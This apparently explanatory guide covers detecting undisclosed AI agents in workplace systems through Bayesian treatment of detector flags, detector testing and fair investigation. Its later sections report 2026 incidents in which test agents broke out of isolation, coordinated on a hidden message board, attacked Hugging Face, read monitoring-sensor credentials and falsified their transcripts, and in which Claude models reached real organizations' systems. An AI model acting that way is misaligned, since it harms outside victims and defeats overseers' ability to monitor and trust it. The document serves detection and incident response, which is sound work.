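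The objection most relevant to detection is that people can lend their credentials. A personhood credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that a person is using it now. Ana could let an undeclared agent use hers, or sell access to a stranger. Requiring a fingerprint for each use would make lending less convenient, but an agent could still take over once Ana had unlocked the credential, as with a passkey.

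The privacy protections in personhood credentials make it harder to notice when someone lends one. If a credential were active on 50 websites at once, a shared identifier would reveal this, but each website sees a different, unconnected pseudonym. Each website can still limit what one pseudonym does, so an operator who borrows a credential gets one account there instead of thousands. Personhood credentials are therefore more useful against large numbers of fake accounts than for finding out whether Ana or her agent approved a payment.

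## Deciding what a detector's flag proves

Suppose a detector flags one of Leo's unmarked commits at Acme. The chance that an agent wrote it depends on the detector's error rates and on what share of Acme's unmarked commits agents write.

### From a flag to a probability

Let A mean that an agent made the commit, H that a person made it, and F that the detector flagged it. P(A | F) is the probability of A given F. Bayes' rule gives the two probabilities that matter:

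P(A | F) = P(F | A) · P(A) / P(F)

P(H | F) = P(F | H) · P(H) / P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F):

P(A | F) / P(H | F) = [P(A) / P(H)] × [P(F | A) / P(F | H)]

The left side is the odds of an agent after the flag. The first bracket is the odds before it, which come from the base rate. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate. It measures how strong the flag is as evidence.

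In the commit study by Horikawa and colleagues, agents made 5.9% of the test commits, so the odds that a commit came from an agent were 0.059/0.941, or about 0.063, before a flag. The most precise detector had a precision of 33.2%, which is odds of 0.332/0.668, or about 0.50. Its flag multiplied the odds by about 7.9. If the detector's error rates stay the same, we can use that multiplier to calculate its precision at any other base rate.

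| Agents' share of commits | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 0.063 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 3.4 | 77% |

The same flag on Leo's commit would probably be wrong in a team that rarely uses agents and right in one that uses them daily. A missing flag is weak evidence too. It multiplies the odds that an agent wrote the commit by about 0.54, so at a 5.9% base rate, an unflagged commit still has a 3.3% chance of being an agent's.

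Acme doesn't know its own base rate, because the agents it is looking for are undisclosed. It can estimate the rate from the share of commits the detector flags, q, if it knows the recall r and the false positive rate f:

base rate = (q − f) / (r − f)

If a detector flags 8% of Acme's commits, and it has the study's recall of 49.7% and false positive rate of about 6.3%, Acme would estimate that agents made about 4% of all its commits. But if the false positive rate for Acme's developers is 8%, slightly higher than in the study, the estimate falls to zero. Acme should check whether its decision changes across a range of base rates.

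The likelihood ratio can change as well. The detector that Horikawa and colleagues left unchanged for more than a year became more precise for Claude Code as that agent's share of commits grew. But the study's figures imply that a flag multiplied the odds by roughly 10 at the start and about 4 at the end, so each flag became weaker evidence. The ratio falls further for an agent missing from the detector's training data. When the researchers left Claude Code out, a flag from the same kind of detector as in the table multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

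### When two flags count as one

A second detector might flag Leo's commit too. If its flag also multiplies the odds by 7.9, it is tempting to multiply twice, which raises the probability from 5.9% to about 80%. The correct rule for two flags is

P(F₁, F₂ | A) / P(F₁, F₂ | H) = [P(F₁ | A) / P(F₁ | H)] × [P(F₂ | A, F₁) / P(F₂ | H, F₁)]

The last bracket is the second detector's ratio among commits that already have the first flag. Acme can replace it with the second detector's ordinary ratio if the first flag doesn't change the chance of the second, among agents' commits and separately among people's. The two flags are then independent within each group.

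Two detectors that read the same commit message usually aren't independent. Suppose each flags 500 of 1,000 agent commits and 63 of 1,000 human ones, a ratio of about 8. If their flags were independent within each group, both detectors would flag about 250 agent commits and 4 human ones, a ratio of about 63. But if both mostly react to long messages, they might both flag 400 agent commits and 50 human ones. That ratio is still 8, so the second flag adds almost nothing.

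The detectors in the commit study share this weakness. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the message features from XGBoost, its ROC AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of features barely changed it. TF-IDF's ROC AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600 on commits of similar size. A developer who writes long commit messages could trigger both detectors.

Evidence from Leo's laptop is more useful because a wordy commit message can't create it. The case is stronger if Windows shows that a coding agent was running in the same project folder when he made the commit. But the two clues may have a common cause. Leo might write all the code himself and keep an agent open to answer questions and polish his commit messages. The safest way to combine signals is to count how often they occur together in work whose origin Acme already knows.

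### Testing a detector on known work

Acme can create that work by asking several agents and a group of volunteers to do the same tasks in test copies of its systems. It can then mix the results, unmarked, into the items its analysts review, so that the analysts don't know which items are part of the test.

Known human work is harder to get than known agent work. Volunteers can produce it on computers with no access to a model. Another source is commits from before coding agents existed, but Horikawa and colleagues found that people's commit messages have since grown longer, so old commits would probably make the false positive rate look too low.

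The laptop test by Canale and Soulis is a good model for the mix because it included AI components that weren't agents and ordinary programs that behaved like agents. Acme should add fixed scripts that call a model, such as Ben's nightly summary. Repeating each run shows whether a result is stable, but five runs of nine programs still test the detector on only nine programs.

A small test can't establish a low error rate. To conclude with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, Acme would need about 300 human sessions with no false flags. The sessions should also come from many people, since 300 sessions from five clerks would mostly reflect those clerks' habits.

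Acme should measure errors separately for the ledger, the mailbox, the repository and the laptops, and look at who gets flagged within each, because an average can hide a high error rate for a small group. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* measured a 2.58% false positive rate for one set of browser checks. Acme could have the same average with a rate of 1% for most staff and 80% for the one person in 50 who uses dictation software.

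The threshold for acting should depend on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that an agent acted, acting on the flag has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A detector can be good enough to justify a phone call but far too weak to support a disciplinary case. Suppose a call to confirm new bank details costs $20 of staff time, and skipping it when an undisclosed agent made the change costs $2,000 on average. Acme should call whenever the probability that such an agent made the change is above about 1%. If Acme considers a wrongful accusation 50 times as bad as leaving an unapproved agent unpunished, it should accuse someone only when the probability that they used one is above about 98%. A commit flag that multiplies the odds by 7.9 would reach that level only if agents made at least about 86% of all commits.

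These measurements go out of date, so Acme should rerun the known agents every month and after any major update to a model, an agent program or one of its own forms.

### People and tools that look like agents

Most false alarms will have ordinary causes, and some will hit the same people repeatedly.

| Person or tool | What a detector may record | What could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who uses dictation software or a screen reader | Whole sentences at once, no pointer path | A demonstration, or a list of approved tools |
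| Password manager | Login fields that fill without key presses | The browser's list of extensions |
| Macro or text expander | Bursts of text with nearly equal gaps | The saved macro |
| Remote desktop session | Pointer jumps and delayed key presses | The remote connection's log |
| Code editor with a built-in terminal, or an administrator's script | A network connection and a command shell | The program's name and the service it contacts |
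| Human assistant with access to a mailbox | Replies while the owner is on vacation | The mailbox's sharing settings |
| Developer who writes long, structured messages | A high score from a commit detector | Their commits from earlier years |

Acme should let staff add a tool to the approved list without giving a reason, because requiring one could force someone to reveal a disability.

A detector can also correctly identify automation but mistake it for AI. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business. In filings with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, reported by Bloomberg, the bank cited alleged "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". It didn't say in the filings how it had discovered this or what the employees had used. There is no evidence that the bank was mistaken, and the case wasn't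 about AI agents. But very regular typing can come from a device that presses keys to fake work, an agent that fills in real forms, perhaps without approval, or a macro that helps someone with an injured hand do ordinary work. An employer couldn't distinguish between these from typing data alone.

### Investigating a flag

Suppose a detector flags a form that Ana's account used to change a supplier's bank details, because the text appeared all at once and the pointer jumped between fields. Acme can hold the next payment to that supplier immediately, because it can do so without accusing anyone.

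The investigator should copy the evidence and give someone else a hash of the copies before anyone resets Ana's password or reinstalls her laptop, because a repair can destroy the evidence. The investigator should start with what disappears fastest. On Ana's laptop, that means the running programs, open connections and recently looked-up internet names, some of which last only a minute. The ledger, login and page records can follow.

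**A different kind of evidence is more useful than a second typing detector**, which would mostly repeat the first. The investigator should list the possible explanations and find a record that would differ depending on which is true. A browser agent would normally have contacted a model, while a text expander wouldn't. An entry in the remote desktop log could explain the pointer jumps. The investigator should look just as hard for records that would clear Ana.

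A neutral question to Ana, such as "How did you enter this supplier?", is better than "Did you use AI?" because she may not think of her browser assistant as an AI agent. She should see what the detector recorded and have a chance to show how she works. If she repeats the task with her usual text expander and produces the same pattern, that is good evidence for her account. A denial alone is weaker evidence, because an employee who fears dismissal might deny using an agent whether or not she had. But doubting her denial doesn't make the flag stronger evidence.

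**Unapproved use is a separate question from harm.** Acme should call the supplier on a number it already had. If the new bank details are correct, Ana may have broken a software rule without causing a loss, and registering the agent could be enough. If they are false, Acme needs to stop a fraud, whether Ana or an agent typed them. It also matters whether Ana knew the rule and whether her manager had been happy with the agent's work.

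The written finding should answer five questions separately, as in this example: which account acted (known), whether a program entered the text (very likely), whether a language model directed that program (unknown), whether Ana authorized it (unknown), and whether anyone suffered a loss (no). The file should include the detector's error rates, the assumed base rate, and any explanation the investigator couldn't rule out, so that later readers don't mistake a flag for proof.

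### A pull request that stayed unresolved

Some cases are never resolved. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The project's maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, but the commits had no marks identifying an agent, and the contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion.

More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but they aren't 240 independent pieces of evidence, because they could all have been reacting to the same size and style. The missing mark doesn't settle the matter either, since users can remove marks. Both the contributor's account and the maintainer's are possible. A researcher who counted every unmarked commit as human would have classified these as human without any real basis.

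Records from the contributor's computer, such as an editor's history or an agent's session files, might have helped show who wrote the code, but a volunteer project has no right to demand them, and the contributor could have edited them. The maintainer could still have made a decision without knowing that. Even if a person wrote every line, it would be fair to refuse a change to 95 files because nobody has time to review it, or to ask the contributor to split it up and explain each part.

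### How investigators traced the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, investigators had to work out both whether an agent had acted and whose agent it was. OpenAI was using computers that were supposed to be isolated to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to July 9–13. The agents had been leaving one another messages in an internal server that stored software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

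OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a series of earlier traces.

| Date | Trace | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were unaware of the board's significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to the test and the message board, and let the test continue |
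| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the package server | Staff found an intruder's account, took the server offline and revoked credentials; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |
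| July 20 | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The attribution came about eight weeks after the first sighting and 23 days after the first alert. The June 27 alert was genuine, and staff correctly identified the agents behind it but misjudged how serious it was. A more accurate detector wouldn't have prevented that mistake, although a clearer rule for responding might have. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

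The July 5 response also shows how a repair can affect the evidence. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. The agents built a new board by July 8.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorted the company's security alerts and that the correlation between them exposed the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later technical report found that several tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. The attackers moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts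 so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys, which it says took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused much of this work because the logs contained attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous system was responsible because of the number of actions and the many short-lived machines behind them. But on July 16 the company still didn't know which model was involved, and its announcement didn't name an operator.

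OpenAI linked its July 19 alert to Hugging Face's investigation by comparing records. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realized that the two incidents were one.

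Matching credentials alone would have left some doubt, because some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used came from public places, where another intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the outside service. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for all three to appear in both investigations. None of this evidence depended on how the agents wrote or how fast they worked.

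The agents' own records were less reliable. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. They did this because they wrongly believed the test's scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. Axios reports that agents also read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An investigator in a similar case should compare an agent's transcript with logs from the systems it touched, and check whether the agent could have changed those logs.

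METR's review also had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so the history of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI's account. That account is more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but it may still be incomplete.

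OpenAI has since set a rule for serious alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning. If the staff on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes sense when a false alarm only interrupts a test, but it would be a bad rule for accusing an employee, who would have half an hour to prove their innocence.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same incident isn't an independent test. The alert would also have needed a better response than the one on June 27.

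### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reports that Anthropic reviewed old test transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that covered a fourth case. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

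According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic missed the fourth case when it first used AI agents to scan 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. The first search therefore found three of the four known incidents, so its recall was at most 75%. Four cases are far too few to estimate the recall of the wider search.

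The base-rate problem is extreme when incidents are this rare. If a search of 481 million transcripts had a false positive rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about 481 of them. Even if it also flagged all four incidents, and each was in a single transcript, less than 1% of its flags would be correct. People or a second, more careful program would have to check every flag, and even if they found no real cases, the first pass could have missed some. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so an independent team can look for any missed cases there.
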